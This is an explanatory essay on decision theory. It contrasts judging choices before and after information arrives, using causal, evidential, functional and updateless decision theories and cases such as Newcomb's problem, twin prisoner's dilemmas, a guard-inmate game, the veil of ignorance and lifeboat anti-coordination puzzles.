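# Judging decisions before or after the facts are known: policies, twins and the veil of ignorance in decision theory

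## What changes when a choice is judged before its information arrives?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will bring about. In most versions, the agent lists the acts open to it and the states the world might be in. It then gives each state a probability and each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much it wants that outcome. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard definition of an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the corresponding states. For someone who values every dollar equally, a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so betting is better than not betting.

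Agents usually learn something before they act. A doctor who has a test result asks which treatment is best for a patient with that result. A hospital writing a protocol must decide which treatment should follow each possible result. The doctor is evaluating an act, while the hospital is evaluating a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each piece of information the agent might receive. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, and statisticians call the same thing a "decision rule". The hospital uses its prior, the probabilities it holds before any result comes in. The doctor has updated, replacing the prior probability of each disease with its probability given the result.

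With respect to the test result, the hospital's standpoint is *ex ante* and the doctor's is *ex post*. Both words are relative to a particular piece of information: a doctor who has seen the blood test but not the X-ray is ex post about the first and ex ante about the second. (Usage varies. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call the doctor's position "interim" and keep "ex post" for the time when no uncertainty is left.)

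The doctor and the hospital nearly always reach the same answer. In a few kinds of cases they don't, and decision theorists disagree about which answer the agent should follow.

### Four theories of choice

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the usual way to tell the main theories apart. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

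Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected effects. The agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking two is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the rationale that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at signs of one.

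Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of each would be. Learning that one had taken a single box would be excellent news, worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 in expectation, against $11,000 for taking both. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two theories side by side, and the formulas differ in one term. Simplified so that an act a and a state s together fix the outcome, they are:

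CDT: Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

EDT: Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Unlike a causal agent, an evidential agent treats her own act as evidence about the state. The same paper describes a case in which this looks foolish. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of one, so an agent following the simple form of EDT would not pet it.

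Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. The predictor in Newcomb's problem contains an accurate model of the procedure, so the prediction varies with the output and the agent takes one box. The parasite contains no such model, so the agent pets the kitten. FDT's weak point is that the agent must suppose her procedure gives an output other than the one it gives. Since a decision procedure is a mathematical function with one correct output for each input, she has to imagine a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there is no good model of how to do this, and Yudkowsky and Soares count it as the main open question.

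Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to a 2009 post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, whatever it has since learned. McAllister (2011) describes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. When an input arrives, the agent looks up what the best mapping prescribes for it. The agent needs a prior to do this, and Abram Demski, who is sympathetic to UDT, concedes in *Coherent Care* that this is a real drawback, because a description of the situation at the moment of choice does not supply a prior.

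Philosophers have not settled on any of the four. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. As recently as August 2026, *When to take one box, when to take two* defended the causal verdict with a series of cases that use realistic prediction methods, and challenged opponents to say where in the series they disagree with CDT.

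### When the best acts make up the best policy

The value of a policy is a sum over the observations the agent might make:

V(policy) = Σₒ P(o) · EU(act the policy prescribes at o, given o)

P(o) is the prior probability of observation o, and the second factor is the expected utility of the prescribed act after the agent updates on o.

Suppose a test for bacterial infection comes back positive 40% of the time. After a positive result the infection is bacterial with probability 0.9, and after a negative one with probability 0.1. An antibiotic is worth 10 if the infection is bacterial and 4 if it is viral; withholding it is worth 0 and 8. After a positive result, then, treating has an expected utility of 9.4 and withholding 0.8. After a negative result the figures are 4.6 and 7.2. There are four policies:

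| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Treat after either result | 0.4 × 9.4 + 0.6 × 4.6 = 6.52 |
| Treat only after a positive | 0.4 × 9.4 + 0.6 × 7.2 = 8.08 |
| Treat only after a negative | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 4.6 = 3.08 |
| Never treat | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 7.2 = 4.64 |

The winning policy consists of the two acts that a doctor would choose after seeing each result. This holds whatever the numbers, because each act appears in only one term of the sum, so maximising each term maximises the sum. (Observations with a prior probability of zero are an exception of no practical interest, since the act prescribed for them doesn't affect the sum.) Dai's 2009 post gives another example. An agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white, and is scored on accuracy. It never updates explicitly, yet the policy with the best average score is to announce the share of red among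 the remaining balls, which is exactly what ordinary updating would give.

The argument assumes, among other conditions, that the agent is free to combine any act after one observation with any act after another, a requirement that Lim and Park state formally. A hospital that must make the same choice for every patient lacks this freedom. It would choose to treat everyone (6.52 against 4.64), and the doctor of a patient with a negative result would then want to break the protocol.

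The agent must also have a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study agents who hold a set of probability distributions and guard against the worst one. In an example they take from Peter Walley, a fair coin is tossed twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Such an agent is offered a bet that wins $3 if the second toss lands heads and loses $1 otherwise. Before the first toss she accepts, because the chance of heads on the second is one half however the tosses are connected, and the bet's expected value is $1. After she sees the first toss, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case she is certain to lose $1, so she declines. Lim and Park find reversals of this sort across many of the rules that econometricians recommend. Grünwald and Halpern note that these reversals cannot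 happen with a single distribution. Twins and predictors cause trouble even for an agent with a single sharp prior, so that trouble must have a different source.

### Where the sum breaks

They do it by making one act affect several terms of the formula above. In that formula, what the agent gets after observation o depends on the act prescribed at o. If it also depends on what the policy prescribes after some other observation, the terms can no longer be maximised one at a time, because an act that is best within its own term may lower the total.

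In a simple example, two people are twins in the decision-theoretic sense, meaning they use the same decision procedure and so choose alike when given the same information. A fair coin decides which of them gets a red card and which a blue one. The holder of the red card may pay $10, and if she does, the holder of the blue card receives $100. Each cares only about her own money. Before seeing her card, each twin can expect 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 if the policy is to pay when red, and nothing if the policy is to refuse. But a twin who has seen that her card is red is choosing between losing $10 and losing nothing. She could receive the $100 only if she held the blue card, in which case she would have no choice to make and the payment would depend on what the shared procedure does when given red.

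A predictor can take the twin's place. In the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, for instance, a predictor rewards the agent when a coin lands one way if she would have paid when it landed the other way. A predictor can also change the weights in the sum, by making an observation more or less likely depending on how the agent would respond to it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an automated stock trader and a blackmailer who can predict it. The blackmailer releases a destructive virus only if he is confident that the trader will pay $100 million to have it switched off. Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so paying is the better act. But if the trader's policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never releases the virus and the trader loses nothing.

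The payoffs determine how strong the dependence has to be. In Newcomb's problem with the payoffs above, a policy of taking one box does better when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The simulations in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) used other payoffs, which put the threshold at 55%. A learning agent whose rewards depended on its policy found the better option both above and below that threshold.

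Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* draws a similar boundary. Updating before choosing is adequate when the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually gets. Choosing a policy also works when the payoff depends on what the agent would have done given inputs it never got. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who updates, but not the reverse, so policy selection is at least as good when judged by the prior. This doesn't establish that the prior is the right standard, which the twin with the red card has some reason to doubt.

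### Twins who know everything about their situation

It would be easy to conclude that twins cooperate only when they are ignorant of something. The best-known twin case is a counterexample. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each either cooperates or defects. Both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

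| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent assigns the twin's cooperation a probability p that her own act cannot affect. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000p and defecting is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she defects whatever p is. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because the payoff is $1,000,000 if she learns that she has cooperated and $1,000 if she learns that she has defected. An FDT agent compares the same two figures, but she excludes the two cells of the table where the twins choose differently because they would require one function to return different outputs for the same input.

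The twin's choice does not always have to match. If the two choices match with probability q, an evidential agent values cooperating at $1,000,000q and defecting at $1,000q + $1,001,000(1 − q), so it prefers to cooperate whenever q is above 0.5005. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. The threshold is the same as in Newcomb's problem because the two problems have the same structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979.

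Schwarz thinks all this gets rationality wrong. In his version, where the payoffs are prison terms, confessing is rational, and the clones who stay silent are irrational but happen to fare better. He accepts that there is something to explain, but prefers to explain it by what people care about. A prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own has a good causal reason to stay silent. The twins in the table each want only their own money, so if they cooperate, it is because their acts are linked.

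Each twin knows everything about the set-up, including the payoffs, who she is and that the other is her twin. Because both have received the same information, the policy has a single entry and its value a single term, so judging the choice from an earlier, more ignorant standpoint would not alter the comparison for an evidential or functional agent. Knowing how the game works does not break the link between their choices. But an evidential agent who had watched her twin's move would defect, because she could learn nothing new about it from her own act. The link can also weaken if the twins receive *different* information. If one is told that she holds the red card and the other that she holds the blue, the same procedure has two different inputs and may give different answers.

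### The veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance is a standpoint that deliberately leaves out certain facts, such as which person one is. In theories of justice, John Rawls, who named the idea, and John Harsanyi before him asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own places in it. Formally this is very close to choosing a policy, because a place in society is a piece of information a person might receive, and the rule has to cover everyone who might receive it. The veil can also hide other kinds of information. *Dynamic Rawlsian Policy* (Brendon and Ellison, 2012) applies it to economics, where policymakers at different dates want different things, and proposes setting policy behind a veil that hides timing. When decision theorists ask what a guard and an inmate would have agreed to before either knew his role, they treat the role as one more observation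 and judge the choice from before that observation arrives.

The ignorance may be real, as when the hospital wrote its protocol before the patient arrived, or deliberately imagined, as with Rawls's parties, who never existed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) allows for both by describing the ex ante perspective as that of an earlier time that may be hypothetical. It also examines a case in between, where the agent really is unsure who she is. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent deciding now may be the simulation, whose choice causally determines whether the box is filled. If she thinks the odds of this are even, taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so a causal agent takes one box without any pretence.

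### Standpoint and supposition

A standpoint determines which facts count as known. A supposition rule determines what else should change when the agent imagines a different act, and CDT, EDT and FDT differ over which rule to use. A causal agent lets only the act's effects vary, an evidential agent lets everything correlated with the act vary, and a functional agent lets whatever depends on the procedure that produces the act vary.

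CDT can give different verdicts on the same choice depending on when the choice is judged. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent who is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, with a payoff of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Before the copying, she would rewrite herself to cooperate, since the change would cause both players to cooperate. After the copying, she would defect, even though her preferences have not changed. An earlier standpoint changes the verdict only if it is early enough. Cooper and colleagues point out that if Newcomb's predictor had read the agent's DNA at birth, CDT would recommend taking both boxes from every later standpoint. EDT recommends taking one box both before and after the prediction.

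The decision rule can also change while the standpoint stays the same. Mogensen, writing in 2025 on justice between generations, keeps the contracting parties behind the veil of ignorance but has them choose by how good the news of their decision would be. The tradition had assumed that they would consider the decision's effects.

UDT is mainly a view about the standpoint and FDT mainly a view about the supposition rule, though neither is only that. Soares and Fallenstein find two separate insights in Dai's UDT, choosing policies and supposing that the algorithm has a different output, while Demski describes UDT as EDT's criterion applied to policies. FDT can also give verdicts that look updateless. For example, an FDT agent refuses the blackmailer even after the threat has arrived, because a procedure that refuses would probably not have been threatened. Schwarz objects that this evaluates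 an act by situations in which nobody performs it.

In the card game, a twin expects to gain $45 from a policy of paying only if she judges it before the coin toss and supposes evidentially, so that her twin's policy varies with her own. If she judges it before the toss but supposes causally, she holds her twin's policy fixed. The $100 she might receive with a blue card then doesn't depend on her own policy, while paying when red costs her $5 on average, so she refuses. If she supposes evidentially but has already seen her red card, paying is evidence that her twin would have paid too. But her twin holds blue and will not be asked, so she again refuses.

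## Should a guard be lenient because the inmate is his twin?

Twin brothers know that a fair coin toss will decide which of them becomes a prison guard and which becomes his inmate. The guard can then be lenient or severe. He loses 10 if he is lenient, say in extra work and risk, and nothing if he is severe. The inmate loses 100 under a severe guard and nothing under a lenient one, and he has no choice to make. Each twin cares only about his own losses.

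Before the toss, a twin who expects the other to follow the same policy as himself compares two figures:

Lenient: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

Severe: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50

After the toss, the twin who has become the guard compares −10 with 0. If he follows the policy that both twins preferred a moment earlier, he gives up 10 and gets nothing back.

### Why the likeness doesn't move a guard who knows his role

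The guard's payoff is −10 if he is lenient and 0 if he is severe, whether the inmate is his perfect copy or a stranger. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player can treat his own cooperation as evidence that his twin will cooperate too. Here the inmate doesn't get to choose whether to be lenient. The guard's leniency is evidence only of how his twin would have behaved if the coin had landed the other way, and the guard knows that it didn't. Causal decision theory gives the same payoffs, since the only effect of leniency on the guard is the loss of 10.

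So a selfish guard who knows his role is severe under both EDT and CDT. To choose leniency, he would have to leave his role out of the evaluation, as a UDT agent does. It is less clear what an FDT guard would do. Only the guard's procedure receives the input "guard", so setting its output to "lenient" makes whichever twin is guard lenient. If the agent weighs the results by the coin's original odds, leniency is better, at −5 against −50 for severity. If he weighs them by what he now knows, severity is better, at 0 against −10 for leniency. According to the forum post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas don't make clear which weighting is intended.

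Even without knowing his role, a causal twin choosing before the toss would refuse to be lenient, as in the card game, because leniency lowers his payoff by 5 on average and gains him nothing. He would favour leniency if a single rule bound whichever twin became guard, for instance under an enforced agreement. For an evidential twin, the twins' likeness has the same effect as such an agreement, but only while he might still end up as the inmate.

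### How likely must the chooser think it that he is the guard?

Let q be the probability that the chooser is the guard. Leniency is then worth −10q and severity −100(1 − q), so leniency is better when 10q < 100(1 − q), or when q is below 100/110 (about 0.91).

| q | Lenient | Severe | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | −50 | Lenient |
| 0.9 | −9 | −10 | Lenient |
| 0.95 | −9.5 | −5 | Severe |
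| 1 | −10 | 0 | Severe |

With two twins and a fair coin, q is 0.5 before the toss and either 1 or 0 after it. Other values between 0 and 1 arise in larger groups. If identical copies fill every position in a prison, with nine guards to each inmate, a copy who doesn't yet know his position has a 0.9 chance of being a guard. Suppose leniency makes each guard worse off by 10 and the inmate better off by 100 in total. The nine guards together lose 90 and the inmate gains 100, so the copies narrowly prefer leniency. With nineteen guards to each inmate, the guards would lose 190, and the copies would prefer severity.

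In general, if leniency costs the guard c and spares the inmate b, it is the better choice when q/(1 − q) is less than b/c, where q is the probability of being the guard. Raising the harm to 1,000 moves the threshold for q from 0.91 to 0.99. No finite harm moves it to 1, which is the value of q for a guard who knows his role. He agrees with his earlier self about the costs, the harm and how alike the twins are, and disagrees only about which q to use. Gary Drescher, discussing a case with the same structure, argues for keeping the original coin-flip probabilities even after the agent knows how the coin landed. On this view, the agent should give up a smaller sum because doing so would have earned him a larger one had the coin landed the other way.

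Not knowing their roles doesn't guarantee that the twins will agree either. Suppose they know that the coin is weighted and will make one of them the guard 95% of the time. Even if a single policy will govern both twins, the favoured twin prefers severity (−5 against −9.5) and the other prefers leniency (−0.5 against −95). They agree again if they also set aside which of them the coin favours, because each then has an even chance of being guard. If the veil hides only some of the differences between the parties, their values of q can still differ.

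### When the inmate has a choice too

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a "Twin Guard-Inmate Dilemma" in which both twins choose. Someone copies a deterministic agent and assigns the two copies their roles at random. Each learns his own role, neither can communicate with the other, and they play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
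|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would get in the same position. Each of them gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

The post argues that FDT agents would defect here, even though they cooperate in the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma. An FDT agent chooses what her procedure outputs for the observation she has actually made. The guard and the inmate have made different observations, and the same procedure can output "defect" for one and "cooperate" for the other, so neither output depends on the other. Each therefore treats the other's act as fixed and defects. They get 0 and −1, whereas two agents who cooperate whatever their role get 4 and 3. An agent who saw the game coming would therefore want to stop being an FDT agent, and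 FDT's supporters make the same complaint about CDT.

Perhaps both outputs come from some deeper computation that the two roles share. The post considers this and replies that it wouldn't help an FDT agent. She supposes a different output by intervening on it directly, and an intervention cuts the output off from whatever normally produces it. Its remedy is to intervene further up, on the policy as a whole. Wei Dai had already made that change to UDT after finding a similar flaw in his first version. The two rules, with o for an observation, a for an act, π for a policy and U for utility, are:

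Earlier rule: choice(o) = the a that maximises E(U | choice(o) = a)

Later rule: π* = the π that maximises E(U | π* = π), and choice(o) = π*(o)

A commenter, Menotim, then pointed to a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies. The post's author accepted the correction, so the criticism applies only to the simpler formula in the body of their paper.

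The post seems right that choosing a whole policy before the roles are known leads to cooperation. It is less convincing about why. These are the values of the four policies if both twins follow the same one:

| Policy | Value for any q | Value at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either role | 3 + q | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | 11q − 5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 − 9q | 0.5 |
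| Defect in either role | q − 1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the agent keeps the simpler rule and sets only what the procedure returns for "guard", but weighs the results by the original odds. If inmates cooperate, having guards cooperate raises the value from 0.5 to 3.5. If inmates defect, it raises the value from −0.5 to 0.5. Cooperation is better in both cases, and the same is true when the agent sets what the procedure returns for "inmate". The post says it assumes an agent who doesn't update when assessing outcomes, but its guard defects only because he sets q to 1, counting the guard's payoffs and ignoring the inmate's.

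Choosing a whole policy doesn't help when q is set to 1. A guard who knows his role likes "cooperate only as inmate" best of the four policies, because it would give him 6. An inmate who knows his role likes "cooperate only as guard" best, because it would give him 5. Each follows his preferred policy, so both defect. Cooperating in both roles is the best of the four policies only when q is between 0.2 and 0.8. To cooperate, the guard and the inmate need to share a fairly even q. Whether they choose entries one at a time or together matters little here.

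The difference between the two rules matters in the game that led Dai to revise UDT. Two identical agents with the same goals receive different inputs, and they succeed only if they give different outputs. Neither output is better for either input on its own, because the right output for one input depends on what the procedure returns for the other. An agent who picks a whole policy can choose both outputs at once.

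Giving the inmate a choice also makes the likeness between the twins relevant after the roles are known. Suppose an evidential guard thinks the inmate's act will match his own with probability r. Cooperating is worth 4r − 4(1 − r) to him and defecting is worth 6(1 − r), so he cooperates when r is above 10/14, or about 0.71. The inmate's threshold is the same. Whether r is that high depends on how well a decision procedure's choice as guard predicts its choice as inmate.

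With these payoffs, there is a good case that the guard's choice will match the inmate's. Adding 1 to all the guard's payoffs never changes which of his acts is better, so the problem is the same in both roles for a decision procedure that ignores irrelevant constants. The labels "guard" and "inmate" then matter no more than the colours of the twins' rooms. This argument doesn't apply if the inmate can't act, because he then makes no choice for the guard's to match.

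### Twins who are only similar

Real agents are never exact copies, but this makes little difference to an evidential twin before the toss in the original case, where only the guard chooses. Let m be the probability that the other twin's policy matches his own, whichever policy he adopts. At m = 0.9, leniency is worth −10. He loses an average of 5 from being a lenient guard half the time, and another 5 from meeting a severe guard in one of every ten cases where he is the inmate. Severity is worth −45. Leniency is the better policy whenever m is above 0.55.

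The twins' similarity (m) and the guard's information about his role (q) carry very different weight. Leniency requires 10q < 100(1 − q)(2m − 1). Reducing m from 1 to 0.9 lowers the threshold for q only from about 0.91 to 0.89, but at q = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the condition fails for every m.

A functional agent may have more trouble with imperfect twins. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that no real agent computes the ideal theory. Each approximates it with shortcuts that depend on its computing power and its designers' choices. Two such approximations are different functions, even if both derive from the same ideal. An agent who considers only what depends on her own function's output therefore defects, because the other agent's act doesn't depend on it. If she instead treats her output as evidence about the other agent, she cooperates with a sufficiently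 similar one. The post concludes that updateless agents should use conditional probabilities in place of FDT's dependence relations.

One reply is that the agents might be running exactly the same approximation. The post accepts this in principle but thinks the probability is far too low, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference would break the dependence. It takes more seriously the possibility that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems, which may include a standard prisoner's dilemma. But then they would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place.

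This argument counts against FDT only if "the same procedure" means an exact match. Yudkowsky and Soares want a predictor's accurate model of an agent to count as well, but they have no general account of when one function's output depends on another's. According to the post, the evidential version can also fail, because two agents who began with different principles may correlate too weakly, and an agent with little computing power may miss a correlation. In the guard's case, a functional twin who thinks the other runs a different procedure is in the same position as the causal twin before the toss. Leniency leaves him 5 worse off on average and does not protect him.

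### Roles that no coin assigned

Most guards apply for the job, and most inmates are in prison because a court sentenced them. If nobody tossed a coin to assign the roles, the guard may never have had an even chance of being the inmate. Anyone who sets q to 0.5 is then stipulating that the guard should reason as if he once had that chance.

Scott Alexander's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) examines how far a society could get without the stipulation. A hundred men, numbered by strength, meet in random pairs, and the stronger man in each pair can oppress the weaker one at no risk to himself. A god enforces any agreement they sign. Each man knows his own number, and therefore how often he'll be on each side. Mr. 25 will be the oppressor in about 25 of every 100 encounters and the victim in 75. If the oppressor gains one unit per encounter and the victim loses one, Mr. 25 ends up 50 units worse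 off after 100 encounters, so he wants a ban on oppression. Mr. 99 ends up 98 units better off, so he doesn't want one.

But Mr. 99 would ban oppression that harms the victim 100 times as much as it benefits the oppressor, since without the ban he would gain 99 units and lose 100. This is the guard's formula with q = 0.99, where the odds of 99 to 1 are just below the 100 to 1 ratio of harm to gain. Mr. 100, whose q is 1, would not agree to any ban. Unlike the guard, Mr. 99 doesn't have to pretend to be ignorant of anything, because his q is a frequency he expects to experience.

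Mr. 100's refusal undoes the other agreements. He is the only man Mr. 99 has reason to fear, so an agreement without him gives Mr. 99 no protection, and Mr. 99 withdraws. Mr. 98 now has no protection from either of them and withdraws too. This continues down to Mr. 2, so even the second-weakest man has no selfish reason to sign a ban on gratuitous beatings. Alexander calls this result stupid and suspects there is some superrational basis for keeping the agreements, but says he doesn't know what it would be.

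He also suggests making the fights partly random, so that a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the pair's combined strength. Mr. 100 would then beat Mr. 50 only two times in three. Everyone, even the strongest man, would have a real chance of being the victim, so bans on very harmful oppression would appeal more to all of them. A guard who might go to prison one day is in a similar position, though his q would probably be well above 0.91.

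Imagining that they don't know which position they will occupy can still influence what people favour. Huang, Greene and Bazerman ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants for *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. Participants who reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance were more likely to donate to the more effective of two charities and to favour saving more lives in a medical dilemma. This finding is about how the exercise affects people who do it, and it gives a guard who knows his role no selfish reason to do it.

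### What superrational players could do in unequal games

Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term "superrational" for players who expect anyone reasoning as well as they do to reach the same answer. In a symmetric game, they therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice, so they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, as twins who follow evidential decision theory do.

In an unequal game it isn't obvious what choosing alike means, since the guard can be lenient or severe and the inmate can do neither. Even when both players have the same options, mutual cooperation may suit only one of them. Suppose it gives Alice 2 and Bob 18, while mutual defection gives each of them 4. Alice does better under mutual defection, so she has no reason to cooperate even if she is certain that Bob will do whatever she does. *SUDT*, a forum post on a simplified form of UDT, concedes that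 its proponents only have any idea how to solve very symmetric games.

One proposal is to make the game symmetric by having the players ignore which side they are on. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests this for ideal updateless agents and credits the idea to Rawls and Harsanyi. Each player picks a policy for both positions, such as "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". Both are now solving the same problem, and each can expect the other to solve it in the same way. Alice and Bob would compare an average of 10 with an average of 4 and cooperate. The guard would be lenient. But the symmetry comes from discarding the role information, so a guard who sees no reason to discard it has no reason to accept the proposal. (A selfish guard may also object to averaging in payoffs that will go to someone else.)

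A different proposal leaves the roles known and uses side payments. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai split any two-player game with transferable payoffs into two parts. In the team game, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the advantage game, each receives half the difference between his own payoff and the other's, so their interests are exactly opposed. Each player's "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive, is what he would get from the best joint play of the team game plus what he can guarantee himself in the advantage game. The players choose the acts that are best for the team, and a payment between them then brings each player's total to his coco value.

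In the Twin Guard-Inmate Dilemma, the coco values are 4 for the guard and 3 for the inmate, and both cooperate without any payment. When only the guard chooses, leniency gives an average of (−10 + 0)/2 = −5 and severity an average of −50, so the best team play is leniency, worth −5 to each. In the advantage game, the guard chooses severity, which is worth (0 + 100)/2 = 50 to him and −50 to the inmate. The guard's coco value is therefore −5 + 50 = 45, and the inmate's is −5 − 50 = −55. To reach these values, the guard is lenient and the inmate pays him 55.

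If the inmate pays the guard 55 for leniency, both are 45 better off than under severity, so even a guard who knows his role has a selfish reason to accept. But the inmate must have the money, and the deal must be enforceable, because once he has received leniency he would gain by keeping the 55. He is also paying the guard not to harm him, and a deal that reflects the guard's power to do harm is hard to regard as impartial. Still, a twin choosing before the toss would have no reason to prefer leniency without payment. He would be equally likely to pay or receive the 55, so either arrangement is worth −5 to him.

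## What should twins do when a lifeboat cannot safely hold both?

A ship sinks and leaves twins with one small lifeboat. A wave throws one of them into it and the other into the sea, and each was equally likely to end up aboard. The twin aboard can pull the other in, but the overloaded boat then has a 0.2 chance of sinking, which would drown both. If he rows away, he is safe and his twin drowns. Each twin cares only about his own survival. As with the guard and the inmate, only one of them has a choice.

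Before the wave, each twin has a 0.8 chance of surviving under a policy of rescue, since the twins then live or die together. Under a policy of rowing away, each has a 0.5 chance, which is the chance of being the one aboard. Once a twin knows he is aboard, his chance of surviving is 0.8 if he attempts the rescue and 1 if he rows away.

Let q be the chooser's probability of being aboard. Rowing away is worth q and rescue is worth 0.8, so rescue is better when q is below 0.8. More generally, if the overloaded boat sinks with probability d, the threshold is 1 − d. A selfish twin who knows he is aboard would therefore row away even if the risk of sinking were one in a million. But a little altruism is enough to change his mind. At d = 0.2, he pulls his twin in if he gives the twin's life more than a quarter of the weight of his own, because at exactly a quarter, rescue is worth 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8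 = 1, the same as rowing away.

Comparing each twin's own chance of survival ignores whether the twins live or die together, which a bystander might care about. Suppose the overloaded boat sinks half the time. Each twin then has a 0.5 chance of surviving under either policy, so a selfish twin choosing before the wave is indifferent. But rescue means that both live or both drown, while rowing away means that exactly one lives. Parents who dread losing both children would prefer rowing away. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012) studies choices of this kind, in which the only outcomes are life and death, and classifies ex ante and ex post alternatives to valuing them by the expected number of deaths.

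### One seat and no way to tell the twins apart

In a second version, both twins are in the water beside a round raft with one seat. If both climb in, the raft capsizes and both drown. If both hold back, both die of cold. If only one climbs in, he lives and the other dies. Nothing distinguishes the twins. They use the same decision procedure, and each sees the raft in front of him and his twin beyond it.

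Twins who decide deterministically will do the same thing, so both will die. One can survive only if they randomise. If each independently climbs in with probability p, a given twin survives when he climbs in and the other holds back, which has probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where each twin has a 1/4 chance of surviving and the chance that one of them survives is 1/2.

Even this assumes that their coins are independent. Two perfect copies who run the same random-number program from the same starting point will get the same number, make the same choice and both die.

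The twin prisoner's dilemma is easy for twins because they do well by acting alike, but in the lifeboat they need to act differently, which makes this an anti-coordination game. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, posed a version with more players. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a single prize of a billion dollars, which a thinker wins only if hers is the only reply. If they all reason alike and cannot confer, the best they can do is to reply with probability 1/20 each. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and each thinker's chance is about 1.9%. If they could pick one thinker at random to reply, each would have a 5% chance.

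Superrationality doesn't help here because it compares only the outcomes in which all players take the same action. *Superrational types* (2018) proves that every symmetric game has a superrational outcome, because players who act alike get equal payoffs and so agree on which shared action is best. So the lifeboat case has one too, but both of the shared actions are fatal. In one of the paper's examples, the only superrational outcome is for both players to choose b, although both would do better if the second player chose a.

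Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give a milder example. Two identical self-driving taxis must serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they go for the same one. If each taxi tosses a coin to choose, the average payoff is 1.5. This plan is stable, because neither taxi can raise the average while the other keeps tossing a coin. Emmons and colleagues prove that when players share a single payoff, and no small change made by all similar players together would improve their plan, no player can improve it alone either.

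Coin-tossing is less stable for selfish twins, who do not share a payoff. A twin whose coin comes up "hold back" will die if he holds back. If he climbs in anyway, he has an even chance of living, because the other's coin may have come up "hold back" too. A causal twin therefore climbs in. If both twins reason this way, both climb in and drown. An evidential twin sees no gain in climbing in if he expects the other to do the same in his situation, since the other would then climb in whatever his coin showed.

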